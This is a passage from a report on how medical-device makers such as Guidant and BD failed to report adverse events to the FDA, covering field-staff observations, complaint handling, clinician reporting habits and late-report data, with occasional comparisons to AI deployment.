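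This is a fair point about the device, but it does not excuse the missing reports. Five per cent of 7,632 is about 380 patients. Even if the company had been required to report only on patients who were seriously harmed, and the device may have contributed in each case, it would have filed fewer than half of the reports it owed the FDA. The comparison with the trials also depends on the company's own count of the harm, and the reports were meant to let the FDA make that comparison itself.

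Graf argued that Guidant could have avoided reporting thousands of incidents by changing Ancure's labelling to reflect the problems with the delivery system. The argument has some merit, since a stuck catheter would not have contradicted a label that warned of sticking. But the catheter would still have failed to perform as intended, which also counts as a malfunction. Graf's argument would probably have failed for the worst events but might have succeeded for some minor ones. A similar argument is likely to come up with AI systems, whose makers routinely warn that the output may be wrong.

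The device industry drew a more practical lesson about acquisitions. Guidant had owned the subsidiary for two years before Ancure was approved, and The Gray Sheet's *Guidant Ancure Adverse Event Reporting Is Focus Of DoJ/FDA Probe* includes advice that a parent company should begin integrating a new unit into its own adverse event reporting immediately after buying it. OpenAI's deployment company and Ode both bought engineering firms in 2026, and the staff of those firms will have brought their old habits about what to write down and whom to tell.

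### Guidant's defibrillators

In Guidant's next criminal case, over implanted defibrillators, the company used its representatives to reassure doctors. A defibrillator shocks a dangerously fast heart back into rhythm, and a flaw in the Contak Renewal model could make it short-circuit and deliver no shock. *United States of America v. Guidant LLC* (2010), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, sets out Guidant's admissions. In July 2004 the company learned that a patient in Spain had died when his Renewal failed. It stopped shipping the model that August but kept marketing the units already in the field. By March 2005 it knew of twelve short circuits. That month it sent doctors a "product update" about a warning screen that didn't mention the flaw or the death. The company also advised its sales representatives to tell physicians that "nothing was broken", according to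 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*. Guidant said it had informed the FDA of the twelve incidents in separate documents. Its offence was not telling the agency about the update, which was legally a correction to the device. In April 2010 it pleaded guilty to this and to a false statement about another model, both misdemeanours. The judge rejected the first plea agreement, partly because it did not include probation, and in January 2011 sentenced Guidant to pay more than $296 million and serve three years' probation. A doctor who trusts a representative's reassurance has less reason to report a suspicious failure, so a company that misinforms its field staff can lose reports from hospitals as well as from its own staff.

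### Where the Ancure reports were lost

The first three of the six steps from an observation to a regulator worked at Endovascular Technologies. The representatives saw the failures and understood them well enough to devise a remedy, and their accounts reached managers. The process failed at the next two steps, when the company had to judge whether an event was reportable and then file a report. Dollens' word "intentionally" suggests that the failure was more in the filing than in the judgement. So does the fact that, after the patient's death, a group of employees correctly concluded that the FDA had to know about the handle-breaking but could not get the company to tell it. The false list then hampered the sixth step, because the company had concealed the size of the problem the inspector was trying to act on.

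A stricter duty on the representatives to escalate would have changed very little here, since the managers already had the information. The cover-up ended because employees bypassed the company and wrote to the FDA.

One prosecution cannot show how common such conduct is. The Ancure case arose because seven people wrote a letter, and a company whose staff stay silent may never face charges. Ancure was also unusual in ways that made the early steps easy. A representative was almost always present, and the device failed so often that nobody who attended several operations could have blamed bad luck. If a product fails once in a thousand uses, someone who sees it fail may never see it happen again, so reports are more likely to be lost because people don't recognise the problem than because anyone conceals it.

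Deliberate concealment still happens. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged the former chief regulatory officer of ExThera Medical, a maker of blood filters, with hiding reportable events from the FDA in 2024, including the deaths of two cancer patients treated at a clinic in Antigua. The officer agreed to plead guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former ExThera Medical Corporation Executive Admits to Concealing Patient Deaths from FDA*. Patients and their doctors had already reported complications, but the executive responsible for dealing with the regulator did not pass the information on.

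Dickinson (2003), in *FDA*, a column for the device industry, observed that a company with an employee in the operating room can hardly have an excuse for not reporting. Underreporting is normally hard to measure because nobody has a list of unreported events. In this case, having representatives at the operations left such a list in the company's own records, and prosecutors could put the number of missing reports at exactly 2,628.

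## BD: reportable failures left in service records and complaint files

Becton, Dickinson and Company (BD), a large American maker of hospital supplies and equipment, sells infusion pumps under the name Alaris and medicine cabinets under the name Pyxis. BD acquired both product lines when it bought the device company CareFusion in 2015, and one subsidiary in San Diego makes them. Both resemble business software more than Ancure did, because they can exchange data with other hospital systems, BD updates their software after the sale, and BD's technicians and support engineers maintain them for years.

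FDA inspectors found serious faults in this subsidiary's reporting in 2020 and again in 2024. The unreported events were in repair notes and complaint files, but nobody had decided that the company had to report them. For the most part, nobody seems to have hidden them.

### Two million Alaris service records

Alaris pumps deliver fluids, drugs and blood. American hospitals were using about two million of them in 2019, according to *In the Matter of Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2024), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. The Alaris business has made its pumps since 2007 under a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree lets the FDA order the company to stop making and selling pumps if it breaks the rules (BD, 2026, quarterly filing).

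The FDA inspected the San Diego site from 2 March to 6 April 2020. Global Key Solutions' summary of the findings, *FDA 483*, lists complaint handling, device reporting and servicing among the deficiencies. According to RegDataLab, the inspectors cited the site for missing or inadequate servicing and complaint procedures, and for lacking written procedures for device reports.

BD then searched 2 million service records going back to 2018 and reported the events it found. The company described this search in March 2025, after *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) named BD among the manufacturers with the most late reports. BD's spokesperson, Troy Kirkpatrick, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the reports came from this search and were not delayed reports of customers' complaints.

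The explanation is plausible, since the inspectors had cited the servicing procedures, but it is a weak defence. The 30-day limit applies even if no customer complains. If a technician heard of a reportable failure in July 2018 and BD reported it in July 2020, the report was 23 months overdue. BD's need for such a search also suggests that it had not been screening its service records properly as they came in.

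Screening 2 million records afterwards, at one minute each, would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 people working full time for a year. Keyword searches would be faster, but they would miss failures that technicians described in other words.

### Why nobody reads a repair note as an event

A technician writes a service record mainly for colleagues who order parts, bill the hospital and plan the next visit. Those colleagues need to know what was wrong with a pump and whether it works now, while the people who decide on device reports need to know what it was doing when it failed and whether it was connected to a patient.

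A known fault in Alaris pumps shows how easily this information gets lost. A software flaw could let an unplugged pump run down its battery and stop without sounding the alarm. BD (2020) listed this alarm failure among five problems in a recall that February. Suppose a nurse tells a technician that a pump "dies on battery", and the technician fits a new battery, tests the pump and records both steps. That note would be accurate whether the alarm had sounded and the nurse had plugged the pump in, or the pump had silently stopped giving a patient a drug that kept up their blood pressure. The silent failure is reportable, but to identify it the technician would have to ask whether the alarm had sounded, and the nurse who was there may have gone home.

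A service note can also take on new significance long after the visit. In October 2025 BD warned hospitals that dropping or severely jarring an Alaris module could damage its bezel assembly, which supports the pumping parts. MedTech Dive reported that the damage may not be visible and can make the pump deliver too much or too little, and that BD had received two complaints of serious injury. A technician who replaced a cracked bezel in 2018 might reasonably have thought the damage was cosmetic. Anyone reading the same record after the warning would want to know whether the pump had given a patient the wrong dose. A company therefore has to search its old service records again whenever it learns of a new hazard.

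Technicians also don't see incidents at other sites, which sometimes determine whether a fault must be reported. Once a malfunction has caused a serious injury, later cases of the same malfunction are normally reportable, so an apparently minor fault in Ohio may be reportable because of an injury in Texas that the technician has never heard of.

### Pyxis: 92,083 complaints and 544 defect tickets

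A Pyxis cabinet stores medicines near patients. A nurse signs in and selects a drug, and the cabinet unlocks the drawer or pocket that holds it. If the software freezes, the nurse may be unable to get the drug out.

FDA inspectors returned to San Diego in May 2024, and the agency sent BD a warning letter that November (FDA, *Becton, Dickinson, and Company/CareFusion 303, Inc*, 2024). The inspectors had found about 92,083 complaints of medicines delayed because a cabinet froze, shut down or malfunctioned, and 70 complaints that a cabinet had dispensed the wrong medicine. They found no evidence that BD had investigated these complaints.

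Most of the delays probably did no harm, because a nurse can often restart the cabinet or walk to another one. But some happened in emergencies. One cabinet stopped responding during a cardiac arrest. Staff could not remove lorazepam from another for a patient having a seizure. A third failed to dispense the anaesthetic propofol during a procedure, and the patient woke up. One complaint described a death that a delay in getting medicines may have caused. BD's hazard analysis for the cabinets had not accounted for harm this severe.

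The FDA did not say how many of the 92,083 complaints BD should have reported, so the figure can't be compared with Ancure's 2,628 missing reports. If only one in a hundred was reportable, BD would have had to file more than 900 reports.

BD told the inspectors that it investigated only complaints it had already judged reportable. This is circular, because the company would need to investigate to find out whether a frozen cabinet could have killed someone, which depends on the drug, the patient and the length of the delay. A complaint recorded only as "cabinet froze" looks minor, and if BD doesn't investigate it for that reason, BD won't find out whether it was serious. BD also acknowledged that its complaint investigations did not include comprehensive details of the event, the patient and the device.

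The company's software engineers kept a separate list of 544 open tickets for software defects. BD had rated 111 of them, about one in five, as capable of causing catastrophic or severe harm to patients. A defect with this rating may not have hurt anyone, and a programmer may have found it in testing, so a ticket does not necessarily mean that a report is missing.

But rating a defect by the harm it could do comes close to the test for reporting a malfunction. BD had staff who could judge how dangerous a defect was, but it did not reliably show them the complaints coming in from hospitals. BD told the FDA in its reply that product support engineers were not always part of investigations, and its complaint procedure did not require staff to escalate complaints to them. So a report could be lost because the complaint unit never asked an engineer. A software company with a bug tracker and a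 separate customer support queue could easily have the same problem.

### A server that was "not a medical device"

In December 2023 and January 2024, BD received eight complaints about a server used with Pyxis, including some about servers that went offline at three hospitals. BD did not evaluate whether any of the complaints had to be reported. It told the inspector that the server was neither a medical device nor part of the Pyxis system, and it produced a written regulatory assessment to support this. The FDA cited BD's failure to evaluate the complaints as a violation.

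BD's position has some basis. Hospital servers go down because of power cuts, network faults and mistakes by the hospital's own IT staff. If a manufacturer had to report every such outage, the useful reports would be harder to find. A line has to be drawn between Pyxis and the hospital's own systems, and the FDA's letter does not include a general test for where to draw it.

The cabinet is the easier place to start because everyone agrees it is a device. If it could not release a drug because its server was down, it arguably failed to perform as intended, and the usual test for a malfunction applies. If the cabinets kept working without the server, the complaint may have described only an IT problem. Someone has to find out what happened to the cabinets to tell which case applies, and BD skipped this step by classifying the server first.

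BD similarly said that MedBank, a Pyxis cabinet, did not have to meet the main electrical safety standard for medical equipment because pharmacies used it and it was not intended for patients. But BD had received three complaints of MedBank cabinets giving off smoke or a burning smell in hospitals, where extra oxygen in the air can make a fire more likely.

Later faults show how hard it can be to tell whether a problem comes from a networked product or from the systems around it. In May 2025, BD sent customers a correction because a setting could remain in the wrong mode after someone installed, upgraded or re-imaged a cabinet. If the cabinet then received a Microsoft patch, it might lock users out of the dispensing software. The FDA attributed the problem to a software design change. A nurse who cannot open the drawer while a patient waits has no way to tell whether the installer, BD's programmers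 or Microsoft is responsible.

An AI system built inside a customer's organisation has even more parts that somebody else could be responsible for. When the hypothetical prior-authorisation system attached the wrong patient's test results, the fault could have been in the model, in the code that looked up the results or in the clinic's own records. A developer that had to report only failures of "the model" could attribute many of the problems its deployment engineers see to something else. As BD should have done with its cabinets, the developer can ask whether the system as a whole did what the customer was using it for.

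### Six reports on one day

The FDA's letter gives six examples of late reports on Pyxis. The agency received all six on 11 June 2024, 20 days after the inspection ended.

| Failure | BD became aware | Days until the report | What already pointed to a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer would not open | 29 August 2022 | 652 | An earlier recall for the same malfunction |
| Unexpected reboot | 25 October 2022 | 595 | A 2020 report of a serious injury |
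| Power failure, with smoke or burning smell | 25 May 2023 | 383 | Fire risk in a hospital |
| Missing patient data | 27 June 2023 | 350 | A 2022 report of a death |
| Power failure, with smoke or burning smell | 3 August 2023 | 313 | Fire risk in a hospital |
| Power failure, with smoke or burning smell | 12 March 2024 | 91 | Fire risk in a hospital |

BD filed the report on the reboot 565 days after its due date of 24 November 2022, and the report on the missing patient data 320 days after its due date of 27 July 2023.

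Neither case should have been hard to classify. BD had already told the FDA of a serious injury after the same kind of reboot, and of a death after the same loss of patient data. That made the new cases reportable unless BD had evidence to the contrary, and the FDA found none in the complaint files. A complaint handler could have seen this without a doctor's judgement or an engineer's analysis, by looking up "unexpected reboot" in the company's past reports.

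The timing suggests that the inspection prompted the reports. BD had gone up to 21 months without filing them, then filed them less than three weeks after someone looked at these complaints.

### What BD and the FDA have done since

BD opened a corrective action on complaints and device reporting on 5 June 2024, two weeks after the inspection. It promised to move Pyxis complaints to a new system, improve its procedures and training, and review all complaint cases opened since 1 February 2022 and report any events it had missed. It also promised to close defect tickets in order of risk, to track this by the end of June 2025, and to improve the complaint-handling process that had left out the support engineers. In November the FDA said it could not yet tell whether these steps were adequate, because BD had not sent evidence that it had carried them out. BD set aside $28 million for the work,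 according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA also objected that BD had sent customers advisories about failing drawers and doors in February 2023 and January 2024 without reporting the action to the agency. The episode resembles Guidant's "product update". AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1125-2025* reproduces what appears to be BD's belated correction, a recall for drawer and door failures marked "retroactive", with a start date of February 2024 and a report date of February 2025.

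In January 2025 BD also began strengthening the label on some Pyxis products because, according to the FDA's recall record, it had said too little about delays in access to medicines. The warning helps hospitals, since a ward that expects a cabinet to freeze can keep emergency drugs elsewhere. But it should not exempt freezes from reporting, for the same reason that Graf's argument about relabelling Ancure would probably have failed for that device's worst malfunctions.

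In its filing for the quarter ending 30 June 2026, BD reported that it had completed its commitments under the Pyxis letter but could not say whether the FDA would accept them or take further action.

Alaris has taken longer. In December 2021, about 20 months after the inspection, the FDA told BD that its corrections were still inadequate, including those to complaint handling and device reporting. An independent expert then audited the pump business through 2025, and the FDA received the final audit report in January 2026. The agency was still reviewing BD's corrective plan that summer. BD had stopped shipping Alaris in 2020, and the FDA cleared an updated version in July 2023. BD expects to have updated or replaced nearly all the older pumps in American hospitals by the end of 2026.

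BD's problems with handling complaints may extend beyond San Diego. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to BD's factory in El Paso, which makes skin antiseptics, and the findings again included inadequate investigation of complaints.

### Concealment and failure to classify

BD seems mostly to have failed to classify what was in its service records and Pyxis complaints, whereas Endovascular Technologies knew that it owed the FDA reports on Ancure and did not file them. BD kept the complaints, openly explained to the inspector why it had not evaluated those about the server, and handed over a written regulatory assessment, which a company hiding something would not usually do.

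BD's handling of the software flaws in Alaris was closer to concealment. According to the SEC, BD was tracking more than 200 flaws by August 2019, and its experts had put more than 25 of them in the category of greatest potential harm to patients. BD had told the FDA about two of the known problems, the low-battery alarm and an error code that could delay infusions. It did not disclose the others until October 2019, when the highest-harm category had grown to 37. According to the order, executives had learned by December 2018 that the Alaris business had a "historical strategy of avoiding FDA engagement".

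BD had judged the pump safe to use despite the flaws, though the FDA disagreed with its method. The SEC's case concerned what BD told investors, and the company paid $175 million to settle it without admitting or denying the findings. A flaw is also not necessarily a reportable event. Still, BD's own experts had recognised and rated these dangers, and the FDA did not hear of most of them for months or years. At about the same time, the same business had service records containing events that nobody had recognised.

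The two problems need different remedies. As with Ancure, requiring field staff to escalate failures does little to prevent concealment. Countering concealment requires a protected way for employees to report to the regulator, penalties for the people responsible, and inspectors who choose which records they examine.

Whistleblower protection does little when employees don't recognize a malfunction as reportable, because an employee who sees nothing wrong has nothing to disclose. Changes to routine forms and complaint reviews would help more. Service forms could include fields for whether the device was in use on a patient and whether its alarm worked. The complaint unit could check every new case against the company's past reports and the defects its engineers have rated most dangerous. It could also call in an engineer when a failure has no obvious cause. Penalties still matter, since these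 measures cost money and a company that expects no penalty may not pay for them.

BD's assessment of the server may have been an honest mistake, a convenient one or both, and it is not always possible to tell which kind a company has made. A narrow definition of the product saves work and keeps embarrassing reports out of a public database, so even a company that adopts one in good faith has little reason to revisit it. A regulator doesn't have to settle the question if it requires the company to record a reason each time it decides not to report, and then reads a random sample of those decisions alongside the original complaints and service records.

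## What doctors tell company staff when a device fails

Endovascular Technologies and BD already had the information they failed to report. But field staff do not see every failure, and they usually learn of the others only if doctors or nurses tell them. Interviews with hospital and company staff in several countries suggest that many doctors tell nobody, and that those who do speak to a company often want help with the device and do not think of this as reporting.

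### The representative as the person to ask

For *We can't get along without each other* (2017), Gagliardi, Lehoux and colleagues interviewed 22 Canadian physicians by telephone in 2015 about their dealings with device representatives. Ten of the physicians implanted cardiovascular devices and twelve implanted orthopaedic ones.

Most of the surgeons said that representatives attended the majority of their operations, and one said 95% or more. Another had known some representatives for 20 years. Surgeons had become more dependent on representatives because hospitals no longer stocked many implants, so the representative brought them to the theatre. One surgeon described a system for repeat knee operations with 13 trays of instruments and about 300 ways to assemble the implant. The surgeon wanted a representative there to prevent mistakes, and because it meant the company shared some of the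 liability.

The physicians also turned to representatives when something went wrong. One told the company about adverse events to find out whether other doctors had seen the same problem and what they had done about it. The company could also put the physician in touch with more experienced doctors abroad. Another avoided an arm's-length relationship with representatives so as to be able to complain to them. Both had a practical reason to speak, since a representative might solve the problem that day and a form sent to a regulator would not.

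Representatives were less dependable about passing bad news to physicians. The physicians said some representatives disclosed warnings about their devices and others did not. One physician had stopped using a manufacturer's products because the company knew of a problem with a coronary artery wire and left the wires on the shelves.

The researchers invited 561 physicians and interviewed fewer than 4% of them, so the sample may overrepresent physicians with strong views about the industry. They interviewed no company representatives, but they cite earlier focus groups with 17 American representatives of heart-device companies. Those representatives said that clinicians asked them to do things beyond their role, including making clinical decisions. They were reluctant to refuse because they feared damaging the relationship and losing sales. The same fear might also make a representative hesitate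 to question a surgeon closely about a failure.

### Most doctors did not tell the representative either

A second paper from the same group, *Factors influencing the reporting of adverse medical device events* (2018), examined whether and how physicians reported device failures. It also had 22 interviewees, with the same mix of specialties according to UHN, the researchers' hospital network. The two papers almost certainly draw on the same interviews, so they should not count as independent evidence.

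The physicians saw reporting as unnecessary, impossible or futile. They regarded failures as a normal part of practice, which they could manage by switching devices or finding a workaround. Their hospitals had no good system for recording failures or acting on them. They said device companies neither responded to reports nor improved their products as a result.

If doctors told the representative instead of filing a report, the company would still learn of the failure. Desveaux and Gagliardi (2018), in *Comparing the application of two theoretical frameworks to describe determinants*, re-examined the interviews and found that some physicians had informally told colleagues or representatives about adverse events, but most had not. This weakens the case that field staff hear about failures that regulators do not.

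Doctors' silence about failures during surgery does less harm than it seems to, because a representative who is in the room does not need to be told. A surgeon who asks for help with a jammed part may also not remember this as telling the company about an adverse event. Desveaux and Gagliardi found that physicians tended not to regard an event as adverse unless the outcome was catastrophic. The silence matters more when implants fail months or years later. Hospitals often did not record in the patient's notes which device the surgeon had used, and the physicians said that long-term follow-up happened elsewhere. Nobody counted the failures, so we cannot know how many the representatives saw or were told about.

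### Casual questions and "a trained ear"

For *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2025) also interviewed people from the device industry. They accounted for ten of the 31 interviews, which were held in Israel in 2024. Another 17 were with staff of hospitals and other healthcare institutions, and four were with Ministry of Health officials. Israel passed a medical devices law in 2012 but has not brought it into force. Companies report incidents to the ministry under the conditions of their licences, while hospitals report under a general patient-safety procedure.

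An applications manager at one company said that formal reports were rare. Usually somebody at a hospital mentioned a question in passing, and the manager had "to guess that an incident occurred". The hospital had no fixed contact person, so the question might come from a ward, the engineering department or a technician. An application specialist said that the person asking was often the third or fourth to hear of the problem and did not know who had first noticed it. By the time the company found that person, they might have forgotten the details, and some hospitals had already thrown the device away.

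Some companies train their staff to notice these hints. A regulatory manager called this skill "a trained ear", because an adverse event may reach the company as a story or a question. The manager's staff use the word "complaint", which people relate to more easily than "adverse event". The company then decides whether what the staff heard meets the criteria for a report.

Suppose a nurse asks a visiting technician whether it is normal to restart an infusion pump twice in one shift. An untrained technician might just explain how to avoid the restarts, while a trained one would ask whether the pump had been connected to a patient and what happened to the drug while it was off. BD's service records and complaint files often lacked details like these. Under the American rule, the nurse's answer could start the 30-day period even though she had only wanted advice.

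The evidence that this training works is weak, because it comes from managers describing their own practice, and the researchers did not check how many casual questions led to reports. Only two of the ten industry interviewees were application specialists, who deal directly with customers. Most of the others were executives and regulatory managers. All the participants were volunteers, and Mishali and colleagues acknowledge that companies less interested in reporting may not have taken part.

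Field staff who spend most of the day building relationships with surgeons could also miss the people who are most willing to talk about failures. A risk manager at one Israeli hospital estimated that nurses filed about 97% of its incident reports, and a head nurse in an operating theatre complained that doctors reported nothing.

Nurses do not necessarily call the company early, though. Alsohime, Temsah and colleagues (2019), in *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices*, asked 297 intensive-care nurses at one hospital in Riyadh to order the steps they would take after a sudden equipment failure. Most would examine the device first and then go to a supervisor. They tended to call the hospital's own biomedical engineers before the company, and 62% put calling the company fifth out of six steps. The company may therefore hear only about the ventilator or pump faults that the hospital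 cannot fix itself. About 13% of respondents named the manufacturer's representative as someone to whom they could report an adverse event.

### Disputes over blame

A doctor or nurse who tells the company about a failure risks being blamed for it. In Israel, a head nurse said that the company always denied fault and so did she. A ministry official knew of ten or fewer cases in which a company had admitted a problem with its product. A deputy hospital director thought that human error caused about 80% of events, so the companies may often have been right. That gives doctors and nurses more reason to expect that an investigation will blame them.

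Raju, Palatty and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to Reporting Medical Device-Associated Adverse Events*, heard similar complaints in focus groups with 60 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and administrators at a teaching hospital in Kochi, India. Participants said vendors frequently blamed defects on user error. Administrators said manufacturers first denied defects, then replaced whole batches once the hospital produced evidence. Staff were also afraid of getting colleagues into trouble. The hospital reused some single-use devices to save money, and when one of these failed, the vendor often refused responsibility, so staff had little to gain from telling the vendor exactly what happened.

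The Kochi hospital's stores department kept a log of faulty devices to return to vendors, but it did not pass this information to India's national reporting programme. Vendors therefore learned of some faults because the hospital wanted a working replacement. This evidence comes from focus groups at a single hospital and relies on memory, but it does not depend on people judging their own conduct. It suggests that returned goods are a useful place to look for unreported events.

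Hospitals also worry about lawsuits. An official at the Israeli ministry said that hospitals often kept information to themselves after an incident, and shared even less if they feared legal action. Another ministry representative said that hospitals that reported an event to both the ministry and the company often gave the company only partial details. Some hospitals preferred the ministry to contact the company for them because the ministry had more leverage. Hospitals may therefore tell the company's field staff less than they tell the regulator.

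### What people get back

Companies can give hospitals something useful in return for information. One Israeli risk manager said a company would almost always respond, perhaps by promising to collect the product within two hours or by explaining that this was the third such event in four months. The ministry responded to only a small share of the hospital's reports. A ministry official agreed that thanking people and telling them what had happened would encourage reporting, but said the ministry lacked the staff to do it.

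The Canadian physicians, by contrast, said that companies did not respond to their reports. They and the Israeli risk manager may have had different responses in mind. The risk manager spoke for a whole hospital and wanted a particular event investigated. The physicians wanted companies to improve their devices, and purchasing contracts often prevented them from switching to a competitor. A representative who resolves a problem during an operation but never mentions it again may satisfy a customer like the risk manager but discourage one like the physicians.

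Feedback was rare in Riyadh as well. Only 31 of the 297 nurses said their superiors had told them anything about an event they had reported. Yet about 80% considered the manufacturer their main source of information on equipment problems. A company that already tells nurses about known hazards could also ask them what problems they have seen.

Company staff want feedback too. One industry interviewee in Israel wanted to know if a report was one of 800 like it worldwide. Without that information, a representative may conclude that passing on an observation made no difference and not bother the next time.

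### Intentions and practice

Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, combined 19 surveys of health professionals and found that 94% of respondents agreed that reporting makes patients safer. About 45% had encountered an adverse event with a device, but only 17% had ever reported one.

If these were the same people, at most 38% of those who had encountered an event had reported any. The share of events reported would probably be lower, because a nurse who had seen ten failures and reported one counts as having reported. These figures are rough. Eighteen of the 19 surveys took place in India and the other was the Riyadh survey, and the results varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital. Many respondents did not know how to take part in the system they supported, as 42% were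 unaware of the monitoring programme and only 19% had attended any training.

American doctors say they are likely to report adverse events. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* (Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a random national sample of internists, cardiologists and oncologists, of whom 509 (39%) replied. The researchers asked half of them what they would do about an adverse event that was probably related to a drug or device, and the other half what the average physician in their specialty would do.

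| Where the physician would report | Respondent: very or somewhat likely | Respondent: very likely | Average physician: very or somewhat likely | Average physician: very likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 67% | 33% | 49% | 9% |
| Manufacturer | 62% | 27% | 47% | 13% |
| Health system | 85% | 53% | 74% | 31% |

The gap between the two groups is probably due in part to people's tendency to think they behave better than their colleagues and to give researchers respectable answers. "Somewhat likely" is also an easy answer to give. Only a third of the doctors asked about themselves said they were very likely to report to the FDA, and only 9% of those asked about the average physician said he or she would be very likely to.

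Respondents also read in the question that the event was probably related to a drug or device, so they did not have to make that link themselves. In practice, a doctor first has to suspect the device, even when the patient's illness or a mistake during the operation might explain the problem equally well. The doctor then has to find time to report it and know how. Among those who answered for themselves, 68% said they might fail to report because they did not know how, and the same share said they might not have time. More than half said they might not know that they should report.

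Doctors may report to their own hospital's system less often than they intend to. Although 85% of doctors said they were likely to use such a system, Dhruva and colleagues cite a federal inspector general's finding that hospital staff did not report 86% of events to their incident systems. The 86% figure covers all kinds of harm, not only harm from devices.

Some comparisons, however, exaggerate the gap between what doctors say they would report and what they do report. Relias Media's *Almost 50% of docs don't know how to report errors* describes a survey of 338 doctors in American teaching hospitals, of whom 73% said they would disclose an error that caused minor harm and only 18% had reported one. But many of the rest may not have had such an error to report. Another 17% admitted making a minor error without reporting it, about the same share as had reported one.

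Doctors who don't report a device failure may still talk about it. Hoffman's *Physician Attitudes Toward Reporting Errors* describes a survey of 1,082 American physicians, who were more likely to discuss errors with colleagues than to report them to a patient-safety programme because they were dissatisfied with the programmes. A company representative who has known a surgeon for 20 years might well be part of such conversations. Dhruva and colleagues did not ask about representatives, and their sample did not include surgeons, who probably deal with representatives most often.

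### What a formal duty might do to candour

People speak to field staff because it is quick and may get the device working again. They can also talk to a technician without going through their own manager. This matters to nurses such as one in Israel whose department head phoned her just after a night shift and angrily reprimanded her over an incident she was involved in.

Some customers would probably say less if they knew that any remark to a representative could be reported to a regulator. The Israeli evidence gives some reason to expect this, because hospitals there became more guarded when they feared legal consequences. None of these studies compared what customers told field staff before and after a reporting duty came in, so the size of the effect is unknown. A duty to report also brings follow-up questions. An employee of one importer recalled a manufacturer asking so many questions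 about a malfunction that the doctor finally refused to answer any more.

Training technicians to notice reportable problems in customers' questions makes this problem more delicate. It works partly because customers think they are only asking a question. A nurse may feel tricked by the technician if she later learns that her question led to an official report and that the company is now asking her hospital how she set the pump. Telling customers in advance that technicians must report problems is fairer, but customers may then ask fewer questions.

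However, doctors in these studies often stayed silent for reasons that had little to do with confidentiality. They thought the failure was normal, had no time to report it or expected nothing to happen. Requiring the company to report would not make these doctors more reluctant to speak, and it might help the busy ones by taking the paperwork off their hands. In *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, clinicians said that they had no time to report malfunctions and that manufacturers should be responsible for monitoring devices in use. A surgeon with an implant stuck halfway also needs the representative's help, whether or not the company has to report the failure. American hospitals have continued to admit representatives through four decades of mandatory reporting by manufacturers, which suggests that a duty to report need not ruin the relationship,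 although many doctors may be unaware of the rule.

Clinicians are likely to hold back most about user error, which the FDA also wants reported. A nurse has little to fear from reporting a cracked pump, but a good deal to fear from reporting that they may have entered the wrong dose. A bank employee who approved an AI system's decision without checking it would be in a similar position.

Legally protecting people who speak up may reduce this loss. Alsohime and colleagues describe a Danish law, in force since 2004, that protects health workers from discipline or legal action for reporting an adverse event. Reports rose by more than 80% in the first two years. Some of the increase may have come from publicity around the new system, and the law protected people who filed reports themselves, which is different from mentioning a problem to a salesperson. A study cited by Mishali and colleagues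 found that English hospitals that reported more incidents tended to face fewer legal claims. Better-run hospitals may do well on both measures, but a company's field staff could still use the finding to reassure a hospital that worries about being sued.

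## What the FDA's database shows about late and missing reports

MAUDE covers the whole device industry, so it gives some indication of whether Endovascular Technologies and BD were unusual. It is a good source on how often manufacturers report late, but a poor one on how often they and their customers don't report at all.

### Late reports from 2019 to 2022

Everhart and colleagues, whose study named BD among the manufacturers with the most late reports, examined all 4,432,548 initial reports that manufacturers sent from September 2019 to December 2022. The reports came from 3,028 manufacturers and averaged about 3,600 a day. For each one, they compared when the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with when the FDA received the report.

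| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

In the journal's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, BMJ Group said that manufacturers had missed the deadline for more than 1.2 million reports. This figure combines about 600,000 reports that were demonstrably late with reports that had no usable dates, some of which were probably on time. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late.

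Manufacturers were late with about 7% of death reports (1,004 of 13,587), compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the riskiest class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on the least risky class.

These figures probably understate the problem. They rely on dates that manufacturers supplied, and they count any report within 30 days as on time because MAUDE does not mark the urgent events that manufacturers must report within five work days. Manufacturers also often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive, so the true number of late death reports may be higher than 1,004.

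Three companies accounted for 54.8% of the late reports: BD with 25.2%, Medtronic with 19.5% and Dentsply with 10.1% (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Thirteen devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Everhart and colleagues concluded that reporting on time is feasible because most manufacturers do it. They recommended more warning letters and a public list of the companies and devices with the most late reports.

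### Late reports and missing reports

Researchers can't use MAUDE to measure underreporting in the same way, because an unreported event has no record. If all 172 reports that Endovascular Technologies filed on Ancure had arrived within 30 days, the company would have looked punctual in the database even though it had left out 94% of the reports it was required to file.

When a company files reports that were missing, it can reduce its underreporting but increase its lateness. This happened when BD searched its 2 million service records and reported events that had been missing from MAUDE. A company that never searches its old records will appear more punctual than one that does. The public list that Everhart and colleagues propose could therefore embarrass companies that correct their omissions and spare those that don't. The list would be fairer if it separated reports that came from a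 company's own search of its files from reports the company had simply delayed.

Late reports often arrive in large batches. About 42,000 of the late reports in the study, or 7%, were for one glucose monitor. Its manufacturer had steadily sent reports on time, and then every late report on the monitor reached the FDA in the month the company recalled it. Anyone who checked MAUDE a month earlier would have seen nothing wrong with the company's timing. Everhart told Schneider that, because of these spikes, "it seems like FDA can't really stop it until after it happens".

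Prosecutors could count Ancure's missing reports from the company's files, but researchers estimating underreporting across the industry have had to survey hospitals or calculate how many failures to expect.

### Where the 0.5% estimate comes from

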